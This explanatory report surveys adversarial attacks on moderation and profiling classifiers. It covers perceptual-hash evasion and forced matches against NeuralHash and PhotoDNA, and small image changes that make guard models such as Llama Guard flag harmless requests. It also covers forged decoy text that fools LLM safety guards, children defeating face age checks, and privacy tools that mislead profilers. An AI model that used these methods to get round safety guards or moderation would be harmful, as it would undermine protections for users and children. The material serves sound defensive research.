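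Madden and colleagues also tested a simple defence that randomly flips a tenth of the bits in each hash. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn from small changes, and it cut the two higher success rates from 92% to 27% and from 28% to 2%. But it also moves the hashes of innocently edited copies further from the original's, which leaves less tolerance for the edits themselves.

### A defence tested against attackers who know about it

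Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested a two-part defence called DualShield against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. When someone uploads a picture, the operator repeatedly adds random noise to both the upload and the stored picture, compares their hashes each time, and accepts the majority result. An attacker has to push most of the noisy versions past the threshold, which takes a larger change.

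In the second part, the operator slightly alters a picture before it is first published so that copies will match more securely. Anyone who later downloads the picture has to start from this strengthened version.

Across eight hashing systems and three attack strengths, the average success rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8% for attackers with full knowledge, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for attackers without access to the hashing model's internals. At the highest strength, attackers with full knowledge still succeeded 30.8% of the time, but their changes considerably reduced picture quality.

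DualShield made most of the systems worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits such as cropping, rotation and compression. The share of edited copies that no longer matched rose from about 0.25% to 6% on average across the eight systems. For one system, it rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Calculated attacks with full knowledge of that system succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so an attacker might do better with ordinary photo-editing software.

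False matches hardly changed when Sun and colleagues added their defence, but one of the eight systems had already matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test. That makes it useless for moderation, however hard it is to evade. Without that system, the average success rate for attackers with full knowledge would be 13.5%.

DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change can break a match, but the guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those in the tests. Strengthening a picture can also leave visible traces. For two of the four systems on which the researchers measured this, strengthening required noticeable changes to the picture's texture.

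Having to strengthen a picture before publication is a more serious limitation for moderation. A photographer who wants to track copies of a new photograph can do this, but operators often identify harmful pictures only after copies have spread. For those pictures, operators can use only the repeated noisy comparisons, which take extra computing power for every picture checked. On their own, these comparisons reduced the success rate of attackers with full knowledge to 43.8%, and that of attackers without access to the model's internals only from 20.6% to 18.0%.

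## Can an attacker get innocent content removed?

In a false-positive attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier flag innocent content. The victim may be another user, who loses a post or an account, or the operator, whose reviewers waste time on harmless material. The content only has to look normal enough for the victim to use it, whereas an attacker evading moderation has to keep a forbidden message readable. An attacker can also file false reports without changing the content.

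### Harmless pictures that set off guard models

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on guard models that screen requests to AI services, such as picture editors and systems that answer questions about images. The attacker makes small changes to ordinary photographs of landscapes or pets and publishes them. When someone downloads one and asks a service to remove the background, the guard model rejects the request as unsafe. The researchers suggest that the attacker could be a competing service.

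The attacker cannot know what request will accompany the picture. An earlier method used a set of practice requests to calculate the changes to the picture. Against Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, it succeeded on 96.5% of those requests but only 68.7% of new ones. Shi and colleagues instead made the guard's internal representation of the picture resemble features that many unsafe pictures share, and used practice requests only to check the verdict. Their attack succeeded 38% of the time when it drew on one unsafe picture and 82% when it drew on 50.

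The experiment used 100 photographs from each of two research collections, and a language model wrote ten realistic requests for each photograph. The table gives success rates for one collection. The smaller changes altered each colour value by at most 3% of its range, and the larger ones by at most 6%.

| Guard model | Practice requests, larger changes | New requests, smaller changes | New requests, larger changes |
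|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 78% to 84%, slightly narrower than the full range. The researchers call the changes imperceptible based on example pictures and a similarity score, but they did not test this with viewers.

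They also replaced any request that the guards wrongly flagged when it was paired with the unaltered picture. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that this is why the guards' false-alarm rate before the attack was only 0.0% to 0.4%. The success rates therefore reflect the effect of the attack alone, but the low starting rate is not evidence that these guards rarely reject ordinary requests.

The attacker could also choose which category of violation the guard assigned, such as violent or sex-related crime, and between 77% and 81% of attempts succeeded. On a social platform, the category could matter more than the false alarm itself, because some categories carry much harsher penalties.

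### Would the attack work on a social platform?

In the test closest to an ordinary upload, Llama Guard received the picture without any text. The attack still succeeded on 75% of the pictures in one collection and 78% in the other, so it does not depend on someone asking an AI service a question.

The attack depends on knowing the model. All the results above assume white-box access, which is realistic only if the operator uses a guard that anyone can download. When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made for one guard on the other three, the success rate fell to between 0.7% and 3.7%. They see this poor transfer as useful to a competitor, whose own guard would keep working. For an attacker who has to guess which model a platform runs, rates this low are close to failure.

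Platforms also process pictures before checking them. With the smaller changes, compressing the picture reduced the attack's success rate against Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and two kinds of blur reduced it to 67.0% and 61.4%. These reductions are modest, but the researchers did not test resizing or cropping, which are common on social platforms.

Getting the picture to the victim is another difficulty. If the attacker posts it on the target platform, the classifier may flag the attacker's own account first. Publishing it elsewhere avoids that, but gives the attacker little control over who uses it. The method suits someone who wants to annoy a service's users in general, or a rival who can supply the pictures, such as product photographs that other shops reuse. A human reviewer would see an ordinary photograph and restore the flagged post, so the damage would depend on how long the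 victim had to wait for a review.

### The NeuralHash dispute

The equivalent attack on perceptual hashing is a forced match. The attacker alters a harmless picture until its hash matches that of a prohibited picture that looks nothing like it.

This became a public issue in August 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material as users uploaded them to iCloud. The user's device would compute each picture's hash with NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. Outsiders soon extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous users had produced forced matches and released a tool for making more, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

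Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often an attacker could make an innocent picture match a prohibited one. They had full access to NeuralHash and used photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the prohibited list. They forced a match for 90.8% of 10,000 ordinary pictures. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous. The researchers warned that attackers could frame innocent people or flood reviewers with false matches, and that a government could alter pictures popular with its critics and use the matches to find out who had stored them.

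*What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, an Educated Guesswork blog post from the same month, concluded "Not much". A forger also needs a hash from the prohibited list, which Apple kept secret, although the post said some would probably leak. The victim must also keep the forged picture and upload it.

Apple's plan had three further protections. The first was a threshold of 30 matches before Apple could see anything. Apple (2021) reported three false matches in a test of 100 million photographs, but assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would produce 0.1 false matches on average. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, but that figure covers only accidental matches. An attacker who can get one forged picture into someone's library may be able to get 30 in, so the threshold adds work for the attacker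 but doesn't make success depend on luck.

The second protection was another perceptual hash, which Apple would keep secret and run on its own servers so that a forger could not test pictures against it. If this hash wrongly confirmed one forged picture in 1,000, independently of the first hash, there would be only about a 3% chance that it confirmed any of the 30. Educated Guesswork doubted that the two hashes would be so independent. If they work in similar ways, a picture that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

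Finally, an Apple employee would look at a low-resolution version of each matching picture before the company closed an account or reported anyone. This is the strongest protection for the victim, since a forged picture of a dog still looks like a dog. It protects the operator less, because if an attacker got 30 forged pictures into each of 1,000 accounts and they passed the second hash, reviewers would have to check 30,000 pictures. Abelson and colleagues note that false alarms are a standard way of disabling alarm systems. They also argue that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold or search for other material, though Apple said it would refuse such demands.

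Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in 2022, but Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA has the same weakness as NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found matches between different pictures in both with only black-box access. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, then published a mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test pictures. They concluded that both false matches and evasion are easy to cause. A platform that blocks an upload after a single match, with no second hash and no reviewer, has much less protection than Apple planned.

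### Corrupting the list

An attacker can also get a picture removed without altering it. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) describes an attacker who alters a prohibited picture so that its hash matches that of a chosen innocent one. Once the operator adds the prohibited picture's hash to its list, the system flags or removes every copy of the innocent picture. This is a form of poisoning that corrupts the list of hashes instead of a model's training data.

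For censorship, planting a false entry is more useful than forging a match for each upload, because one entry could affect every copy of a news photograph. A moderator who checks new entries might not notice anything wrong, since the altered picture does break the rules, so someone also has to check what the system is removing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human verification of hash matches in high-stakes uses. Apple's requirement that two child-safety organisations in different countries submit the same hash would also make a false entry harder to plant, though it would slow the listing of new material.

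### Coordinated false reporting

False reports need no technical skill. User reports can put a post in the review queue, so a group can draw attention to an innocent post by reporting it.

The clearest documented case is from the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans publicly organised mass reports against posts that criticised their favourite celebrities (study by Zhao and Chen, cited in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, 2023). Meta has also taken down networks of this kind. Abelson and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which people send illegal material to journalists and then report the journalists to the authorities. The victim is innocent, though the report is not strictly false because the material is real.

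There is little evidence on how common false reporting is. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of reports that Yahoo Answers users made and received with the number that the site upheld. The two were closely related, so most reports seemed to be valid, even though the site did not penalise people for wrong ones. However, the study relied on the site's own decisions, so a false report that fooled the moderators would count as valid. A small coordinated group could also badly harm one person without affecting the overall figures. No comparable measurement exists for a large platform today.

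How much damage a group can do depends on how the operator handles repeated reports. Suppose a reviewer, human or automated, wrongly upholds 2% of false reports. If 50 people report one post and the operator reviews each report separately, with independent errors, the chance of a wrongful removal is:

**1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%**

If the operator combines all reports on a post into one review, the chance of wrongly removing it stays at 2%. But this does not help when the group spreads its reports across all of the victim's posts. With 300 posts and one report on each, the reviewer would wrongly remove six on average. If three removals closed an account, the victim would have about a 94% chance of losing it. A rule that considers how many of an account's reported posts turned out to be innocent would help more.

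In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 survey respondents stressed the need to prevent abuse of reporting, and some wanted platforms to check that reports came from real people without a political agenda. Checking that a reporter is a real person is feasible, but screening for a political agenda is much harder, since someone with an agenda may still report a real violation. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who frequently submits clearly unfounded ones. This rule would not catch a group of 300 people who each file one report.

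Attackers can also corrupt user signals to get unwanted content past a filter. Spammers send messages to email accounts they control and mark them as "not spam", hoping the filter will learn to let similar messages through.

### How a stricter filter can help the attacker

An operator can respond to evasion by making its filter stricter. In perceptual hashing, that means loosening the match threshold, which also makes it easier for an attacker to force a false match.

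PDQ, Facebook's hashing system, produces 256-bit hashes. Suppose an innocent picture's hash differs from a listed one in 120 bits. An evader has to change an exact copy of a listed picture until its hash is outside the matching threshold, while a forger has to change the innocent picture until its hash is inside. The last column gives Jain and colleagues' estimates of how many pictures a system on WhatsApp would flag by accident, assuming users share 4.5 billion pictures a day and the list contains 100,000.

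| Largest difference that counts as a match | Bits the evader must change | Bits the forger must change | Accidental false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 bits | 71 | 50 | About 1 million |
| 85 bits | 86 | 35 | About 130 million |
| 90 bits | 91 | 30 | About 1.6 billion |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 bits makes the evader's task 28% larger and the forger's 40% smaller. At 90 bits the forger would have little need to forge a match, because the system would already flag about a third of all pictures. The evader would still succeed, since Jain and colleagues' attack worked on every picture they tried against PDQ at all three thresholds. At the loosest threshold, 73% of the pictures needed only changes that they considered imperceptible.

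Lowering a classifier's removal threshold reduces how much an attacker has to raise an innocent post's score to get it removed. If an operator lowers the threshold from 80 to 60, an attacker has to raise the score of a post at 50 by 10 points instead of 30.

Not every defence against evasion has this drawback. The DualShield defence for perceptual hashing hardly changed the rate of accidental matches, but the rates that Sun and colleagues reported do not include matches that an attacker causes deliberately.

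For text, the risk depends heavily on the defence. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) examines attacks that add forged text so that a guard model judges a decoy instead of the real message. A separate detector for these attacks flagged 54.8% of harmless structured text and 87.5% of harmless messages that contained a forged addition with a harmless decoy. Anyone able to insert such an addition into another person's post could therefore probably get it flagged. A guard trained on examples of the attack, with no separate detector, flagged only 5.0% of the structured text and 0.7% of the messages with a forged addition, compared with 0.2% of those messages for the untrained guard.

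## How reliable are age checks against users who want to pass them?

Face-based age checks often combine an age model with a liveness check, which looks for signs that the camera is showing a real person instead of a photograph or recording. Neither establishes whose face it is. The liveness check would not stop a 12-year-old who draws on a beard or has an older brother take the test, because the camera shows a real person in both cases.

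Face estimation has become the most common way to check age in the UK. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services whose users completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. More of these services offered face estimation than any other method, and it accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites in the sample.

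### How often would a child pass without trying?

Some children can pass an age-estimation check without a disguise because the estimates can be wrong by a year or more. According to POST, Yoti reports an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17 and 1.2 years for younger children. POST also cites Home Office guidance that the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance that age estimation provides as low to medium. It cites US government tests from 2024 in which even the best algorithms were wrong by three to five years on average for teenagers. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap, and Yoti's figures are self-reported.

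Even the smallest of these errors matters near a threshold. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the chance of passing depends on how far the user is from the threshold, measured in standard deviations:

**Distance = (threshold − true age − shift) ÷ (1.25 × average error)**

If an age estimator has an average error of 1.2 years and the threshold is 13, a child who has just turned 12 would pass about 25% of the time without a disguise. The chance falls to 9% for a child who has just turned 11 and 2% for one who has just turned 10. A disguise that adds one year to the estimate gives each child the chances of someone a year older, so the 11-year-old's chance rises from 9% to 25%.

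A challenge age, which is a pass threshold set above the legal minimum, makes it much harder for underage users to pass where the operator can use one. If age estimates are off by an average of 2.5 years, a 17-year-old would pass an adult site's threshold of 18 about 37% of the time, and a disguise that added three years to the estimate would raise that to 74%. With a challenge age of 25, the figures would be 0.5% and 6%, but about 94% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age some other way.

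Ofcom found that four of the five social media services in its sample that put adult content behind an age check used face estimation without a challenge age. Several dating services did the same, though they have since begun to make changes.

The UK is due to ban under-16s from ten of the biggest social media platforms in March 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom has named four suitable age checks: photo ID matched to a live image, bank records, digital identity services and face estimation. Because face estimation can be wrong by a few years, Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. A credit card only proves that the holder is at least 18, so 16-year-olds would need another check such as photo ID, which Ofcom estimates 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have.

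### What does a drawn-on beard do?

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how much altering their face helps a child pass an age check. The study tested seven models on three public collections of face photographs, with an age threshold of 13. Three of the models were built to estimate traits from faces, two were general image-and-text models adapted to estimate age, and two were multimodal language models that were simply asked how old the person looked.

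The researchers used software to add beard stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up to pictures of children. They kept the marks deliberately crude, like something a child could do with a marker or cosmetics. Each altered copy differed from its original only in the added mark, so any change in the estimated age came from the mark. The researchers also made photorealistic versions with an image generator.

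The table averages results over all models and collections. The flip rate is the attack success rate among children the model first classified as under 13.

| Alteration | Flip rate, drawn | Change in estimated age, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic | Change in estimated age, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 8.8% | +1.3 years |
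| Eye make-up | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 9.8% | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 15.7% | +2.3 years |

Before any alteration, the models correctly classified 87.9% of the children as under 13, so about 12% passed as 13 or older. With drawn stubble, about 29% passed. A drawn moustache did not change the total, because about as many children went from passing to failing as from failing to passing. One model correctly classified 80% of the children in one collection without a moustache and 87% with one.

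Averages also hide large differences between models. Depending on the collection, drawn stubble flipped 42.5% to 61.4% of the most vulnerable model's correct verdicts, but only 0.2% to 7.3% of the most resistant model's. Accuracy on unaltered faces does not guarantee resistance. The most resistant model had the smallest average error on those faces, 3.2 years, but another model with an error of 3.3 years had a flip rate of 37.3% on one collection.

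The children's ages affect how far these rates apply to real attempts. One collection had children aged 3 to 9, few of whom would be near the threshold. Stubble had an average flip rate of about 18% in that collection and about 27% in the one with children aged 6 to 12. A test of only 12-year-olds would probably produce a higher rate still, but more of them would also pass without any alteration.

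### Who gains most from the same disguise?

Sarridis and colleagues compared flip rates across racial groups in the youngest set of children. Drawn stubble had a flip rate of 24.0% for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for white children and 13.9% for East Asian children. Lipstick had its highest flip rate for Black children (11.4%) and its lowest for East Asian children (6.1%).

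Flip rates were higher for girls than for boys with all four alterations. The relative difference was largest for eye make-up, at 4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys. It was much smaller for stubble, at 19.2% and 17.9%, and for the moustache, at 2.0% and 1.9%, which may be chance.

An operator could report the same accuracy for two groups on ordinary photographs even if one group can fool the check much more easily with a disguise. Disguises change the classifier's result more often for girls, so underage girls can get accounts more easily and the rule protects some children less than others.

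### The boy with the moustache

The best-known case of a defeated age check involves a drawn-on moustache, the least effective of the four alterations. Euronews (2026) relayed a mother's account that she found her 12-year-old son drawing one on his face to pass a platform's age check, which then verified him as 15.

The check got his age wrong, but the moustache may not have been the reason. In tests by Sarridis and colleagues, a drawn moustache added 0.1 years to the estimate on average, and no more than one year for any model on any collection. The boy's estimate was about three years too high. Ordinary error would produce an overestimate that large for a small percentage of undisguised 12-year-olds, and nobody reported the check's estimate for his bare face.

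Stories like this also come from a skewed sample. If 1,000 children try a moustache and 950 fail, a newspaper will hear about one of the 50 who passed. Still, a drawn moustache may affect the platform's model more than it affected the seven models in the study, and a photorealistic moustache added 2.3 years. A child who draws well may get closer to that result than the software's crude marks did.

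None of the seven models was a commercial age check, and Sarridis and colleagues tested them without liveness checks or account data. They also simulated the marks rather than testing people with ink on their faces in front of a camera. Commercial models with smaller errors may resist better. But a liveness check would not catch this type of disguise, since the face is real.

### Teaching a model to ignore the beard

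Age models learn from photographs in which almost everyone with a beard is an adult, so facial hair is good evidence of age unless someone has a reason to fake it. Sarridis and colleagues tried to weaken this link by training a small classifier on each model's internal representation of faces, leaving the model itself unchanged. They included some altered pictures of children in the training data.

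Altered pictures making up just 1% of the under-age examples were enough for the training to work. The best training method grouped similar pictures and gave more weight to those that contradicted the usual pattern. For the most vulnerable model, this cut the flip rate for stubble to 3.7%, compared with 34.3% when the researchers trained the same small classifier in the ordinary way. Across all seven models, the rate with the best method was between 0.7% and 5.8%.

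This is a much better result than moderation models achieved when Jian and colleagues trained them on real disguised posts. One likely reason is that the test was easier. It used the same four kinds of drawn mark as the training, whereas a child can try something else.

The test also included only children under 13, so a classifier that rejected everyone would have scored perfectly. The test could not measure how many 14-year-olds the repaired models would wrongly reject. An operator would need that figure before using the repair, because wrongly rejected teenagers would have to find identity documents or lose access.

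### What if the camera never sees the user?

Another class of attack replaces the user's face instead of altering it. In a study of adult websites, Lavermicocca and colleagues found ten providers that offered facial age estimation. They tested whether recorded or artificial faces could get past each one, controlling the camera's input at three places. They counted a bypass if any face got through within three attempts.

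| Where the researchers controlled the input | Providers bypassed |
|---|---|
| In front of a real camera | 5 of 10 |
| In software that imitates a phone | 9 of 10 |
| Inside a modified phone | 7 of 10 |

Every provider failed at least one of the three tests, and no single approach worked against all ten. These figures count providers with at least one weakness, so they are not attack success rates. A provider that let through only one kind of face counts the same as one that blocked nothing.

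The age model may have made no mistake in any of these cases. If it receives an adult-looking face and returns "adult", it has classified its input correctly, and reducing its average error from 2.5 years to one would not prevent the attack. The weaknesses to repair are in the liveness check and the security of the device.

Controlling what the camera sees takes the least skill, and half of the providers stopped it. The other two methods are more realistic for a reseller than for a teenager working alone. According to Ofcom, two of the four dating services it examined lacked the basic defence of liveness detection when they supplied their data, though the services have since begun to improve their checks.

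### Estimating age from an account

Some models, such as Meta's, infer age from a user's account, so the user does not have to sit in front of a camera. Meta's system also looks for visual cues in the photos and videos that people post. On 31 July 2026, the company corrected its May statement about this feature, saying that the system recognises "general visual patterns" and uses no biometric data to decide whether someone is underage.

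If Meta's system flags an account as possibly belonging to someone under 13, the company deactivates it, and the owner must prove their age to keep it. A teenager who tries to change their listed age from under 18 to over 18 must show identification or pass Yoti's facial age estimation. Meta says its technology for finding teenagers who claim to be adults has placed millions of Instagram accounts in the US, Australia, Canada and the UK under teenage protections, but it does not say how many accounts the technology missed.

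A model that infers age from account activity is harder to fool deliberately than a face check. Users can't tell which clues it relied on, may wait months for a result, and have to keep up the pretence in everything they post. A friend might also reveal their age by writing "happy 12th birthday" under a photo.

However, inference often leads back to a face check. All four services in Ofcom's sample that relied on inference said they might ask for further proof when unsure of a user's age, and face estimation was one of the methods they used. Suppose an activity model flags 60 of 100 twelve-year-olds, and a quarter of those 60 then pass a face check through ordinary error. The 40 the model missed and the 15 who passed the face check stay on the platform, for a total of 55.

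Ofcom tried to estimate how many children these models miss by comparing the number of users given child protections on each of the four services with its own estimate of how many children used that service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Part of the difference may come from people who browse without logging in, whom Ofcom counted and the services generally did not. Ofcom still concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It published no percentage for any service, so the finding gives reason to doubt these models but does not show how many children they miss.

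Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out inference as a way to enforce a minimum age, because a child would have to use the service for a while before the model could estimate their age. The UK's data protection regulator accepts inference for finding under-13s who have got past a robust age gate, but not as a substitute for the gate.

In the US, the main pressure for better detection comes from litigation. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Meta's $18 billion settlement sets more detailed requirements for age assurance than for any other child safety measure. Meta has promised stronger technology for finding both children under 13 and teenagers who give an adult birth date.

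### How do children actually get past?

The charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. According to Particle.news' *UK Kids Are Evading Online Age Checks With Simple Tricks, Report Finds*, 32% of the children had bypassed a check in the previous two months. Euronews reported that 46% thought checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult.

The most common way around age checks was to enter a false date of birth, which 13% of the children surveyed reported doing, according to AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*. AVPA is the trade association for age-check providers, so it has an obvious interest in defending them, but it is right that the survey results look less alarming when each method is considered separately. A false birth date defeats a form that accepts whatever the user enters, and no classifier is involved unless the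 platform also runs one in the background.

Children also described borrowing logins or identification, submitting other people's faces, and drawing moustaches on their own faces. About 26% of parents said they had allowed a workaround, including 17% who had helped their child pass a check. When a parent completes a face check for a child, the child can get in even if the liveness check and the age model both work correctly.

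The table sets out which part of the system each route defeats.

| Route | What fails | Would a more accurate face model help? |
|---|---|---|
| False birth date | Self-declaration | Only if the platform adds a face check |
| Adult's login or identity document | The link between the proof and the person | No |
| Parent or sibling takes the face check | The same link | No |
| VPN, or a site without checks | Coverage | No |
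| Recorded or artificial face | Liveness check or device security | No |
| Child alters their own face | Age model | Yes, if it also resists disguises |
| Child simply looks older | Age model | Yes |

Ofcom distinguishes between bypassing an age check (avoiding it) and circumventing one (deceiving it). It reports that circumvention appears low but warns that children may not admit to it. In one Ofcom survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people.

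Ofcom and Internet Matters count different things, which may be why Ofcom's result seems to conflict with the Internet Matters figure of 32%. Ofcom focused mainly on checks that it considers capable of being highly effective, which excludes self-declaration. Many children had apparently only had to state their age. In January 2026, among 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles who remembered being asked to prove their age, only 43% recalled any method other than self-declaration.

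The easiest way to avoid an age check for pornography is often to use a site that doesn't have one. Ofcom's tracking of children aged 8 to 14 found that 47% of the pornography services they visited had no age check. Lavermicocca and colleagues found checks on 69 of 154 adult websites when they connected from the UK, 38 from France, four from Italy and seven from Germany, so a teenager in Germany will rarely need to deceive a classifier to see pornography.

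These sources do not give the share of successful attempts that involved fooling an age model. Attacks on age models are probably a minority of all evasion today, because the most common method and most of the alternatives do not involve one. That could change if platforms replace self-declaration with face checks, because children who now type a false birth date would have to find another method.

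### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Regulators reply that a check does not have to stop everyone. Ofcom acknowledges that some users will get around any single method, but says highly effective checks work when services implement them properly. It also wants several layers of protection across apps, app stores and devices.

An age check that most determined children get past can still be reasonable if it stops many others. Suppose 1,000 children reach an adult site, of whom 900 are merely curious and 100 are determined to get in. A check that turns away 90% of the curious children and 20% of the determined ones stops 830 of the 1,000. If each group had 500 children, the same check would stop only 550.

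Visits to pornography sites that introduced age checks in July 2025 fell sharply, and Ofcom's tracking suggests that a check often deters children who encounter one. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third, but those visitors included adults, and the data missed some people who used VPNs. Checks also give children little protection if they move to a site without them. Ten of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom followed gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

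Dating apps are a less encouraging example. In December 2025, 12% of UK internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties took effect. The December sample had only 118 people, so it could have missed a moderate change, and visiting an app does not prove that someone passed its check. But average time spent ranged from one to four hours, depending on the app, which suggests that some minors did pass. Of the users who completed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Given the hours spent, it is more likely that the services rarely found the children who got in than that very few got in.

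These were mostly teenagers close to the age limit, using apps that often had no challenge age at the time. The under-16 ban will create a similar situation on a much larger scale. Many 14- and 15-year-olds already have accounts and friends on the affected platforms, so they are more likely to be determined to get past the checks than children who come across a pornography site by chance.

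## Can people hide their age, gender or location from profiling?

When a user edits a post to mislead a profiler, the usual roles reverse, with the classifier as the threat and the evasion attack as the user's protection. The payload is the message the user wants to convey, without clues to a trait they want to keep private.

A profiler has more time to analyse a post than a moderation classifier does. The classifier has to judge a post while people are still reading it, because a spam advertisement that stays up for a day may already have made money for the spammer. A profiler can save a post and run a better model on it five years later, and the user cannot change the saved copy.

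### What do profilers gain?

Inferred traits let advertisers target people who never stated their age or gender. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) also lists identity theft and harassment as uses. A lender or employer that uses software to score written applications may unintentionally discriminate by race or gender without asking for either. This concern motivates *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018).

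Profilers can also try to expose anonymous authors. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, give the example of an employer who wants to know which employee posted a complaint on Reddit. Their software picked the right author from 16 candidates about 70% of the time, after training on roughly 5,000 words by each candidate. When the true author was not among the candidates, it tended to pick someone who shared a demographic trait with the author. An employer whose list of suspects omits the author could therefore blame an innocent colleague who shares such a trait.

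Basic profiling does not require an advanced model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers often predicted traits from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, and that gender and age were easier to predict than personality.

### How Adv4SG alters a post

Li, Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversary for Social Good*, turned evasion into a privacy tool called Adv4SG. It replaces a few words in a post so that a classifier gets the author's gender, age or location wrong:

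1. The tool trains a surrogate classifier on public posts by people whose traits are known, because the user cannot see the profiler's model.
2. It scores each word by how much the surrogate's answer depends on it and how far a replacement could shift that answer.
3. For an important word, it collects words with similar meanings and slight misspellings, then discards synonyms that do not fit the sentence.
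4. It chooses the replacement that most increases the surrogate's confidence in a wrong answer.
5. It creates 40 altered versions of the post, combines the most promising ones and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. It stops when the answer changes, and gives up if that would mean changing more than a quarter of the words.

In one tweet, replacing "awesome" with "amazing" and misspelling "check" changed the surrogate's answer from male to female.

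The researchers tested Adv4SG on 13,926 tweets labelled by gender, 9,281 tweets labelled by US region, and 25,176 blog texts labelled by gender and age group (teenager or adult). The last column of the table averages the results from tests in which the profiler used a different type of neural network from the surrogate.

| Trait | Accuracy before | Words changed, on average | Success against the surrogate | Success against other types |
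|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, tweets | 47.8% | 1.8 of 31 | 97.4% | 41% |
| Gender, tweets | 62.3% | 1.4 of 15 | 74.0% | 47% |
| Gender, blogs | 69.2% | 2.9 of 51 | 88.6% | 64% |
| Age, blogs | 72.9% | 5.2 of 61 | 82.3% | 51% |

Results for individual pairs of models ranged from 31% to 77%. These figures are probably too high, because both models had trained on the same data, and a real profiler would have its own. They also appear to include posts that the second model would have misclassified without any changes. This matters most for location, where the main classifier was wrong about more than half of the unaltered tweets.

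A profiler who suspects that people are altering their posts can retrain the classifier on altered text. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) distinguishes this profiler from a weak one, who trusts the classifier's answer. Li and colleagues tested retraining and found that it made little difference. The largest change was for age, where the success rate fell from 82% to 76%.

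But the researchers then reran Adv4SG against the retrained model, which is a fair test for a user who is about to publish something. Once a profiler has stored a user's altered posts, the user cannot alter them again. To measure how well those posts would still protect the user, the researchers would have had to test the retrained model on the text they had altered before retraining.

### When a wrong answer gives the user away

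On the blog texts, Adv4SG lowered the classifier's accuracy for gender from 69.2% to 9.7%. But the classifier had only two possible answers, so a profiler who knew that everyone used the tool could reverse every prediction and be right 90.3% of the time, more often than with unaltered texts.

Reversing the predictions works only if most people use the tool or the profiler can tell who does, perhaps from unusual misspellings. For a trait with two equally common values, the best protection is to bring the profiler's accuracy to 50%, because its predictions then give it no information, whether or not it reverses them.

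*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) had already addressed this problem by adding randomness. The tool hides a person's city from a profiler who sees which mobile apps they have rated. For each of 25 cities, it finds the smallest set of rating changes that would make a surrogate classifier predict that city. It then picks one city at random, usually favouring those that need few changes, and applies the changes. Sometimes it picks the city the surrogate already predicts and changes nothing, so the profiler cannot simply rule out the city the classifier predicts.

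The data covered 16,238 people, who had rated 23 apps each on average. Without protection, a neural network predicted a person's city correctly 39% of the time. Changing or adding about four ratings per person cut its accuracy to around 10%, no better than guessing the most common city for everyone. Accuracy stayed below 15% when the protection tool and the profiler were trained on entirely separate data.

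Jia and Gong also tested profilers who adapted to the altered ratings. Retraining on those ratings barely helped. Trying to filter out the changes worked somewhat better, but it also discarded useful information, so accuracy started at only 27% and still fell towards 10% as the number of changes increased.

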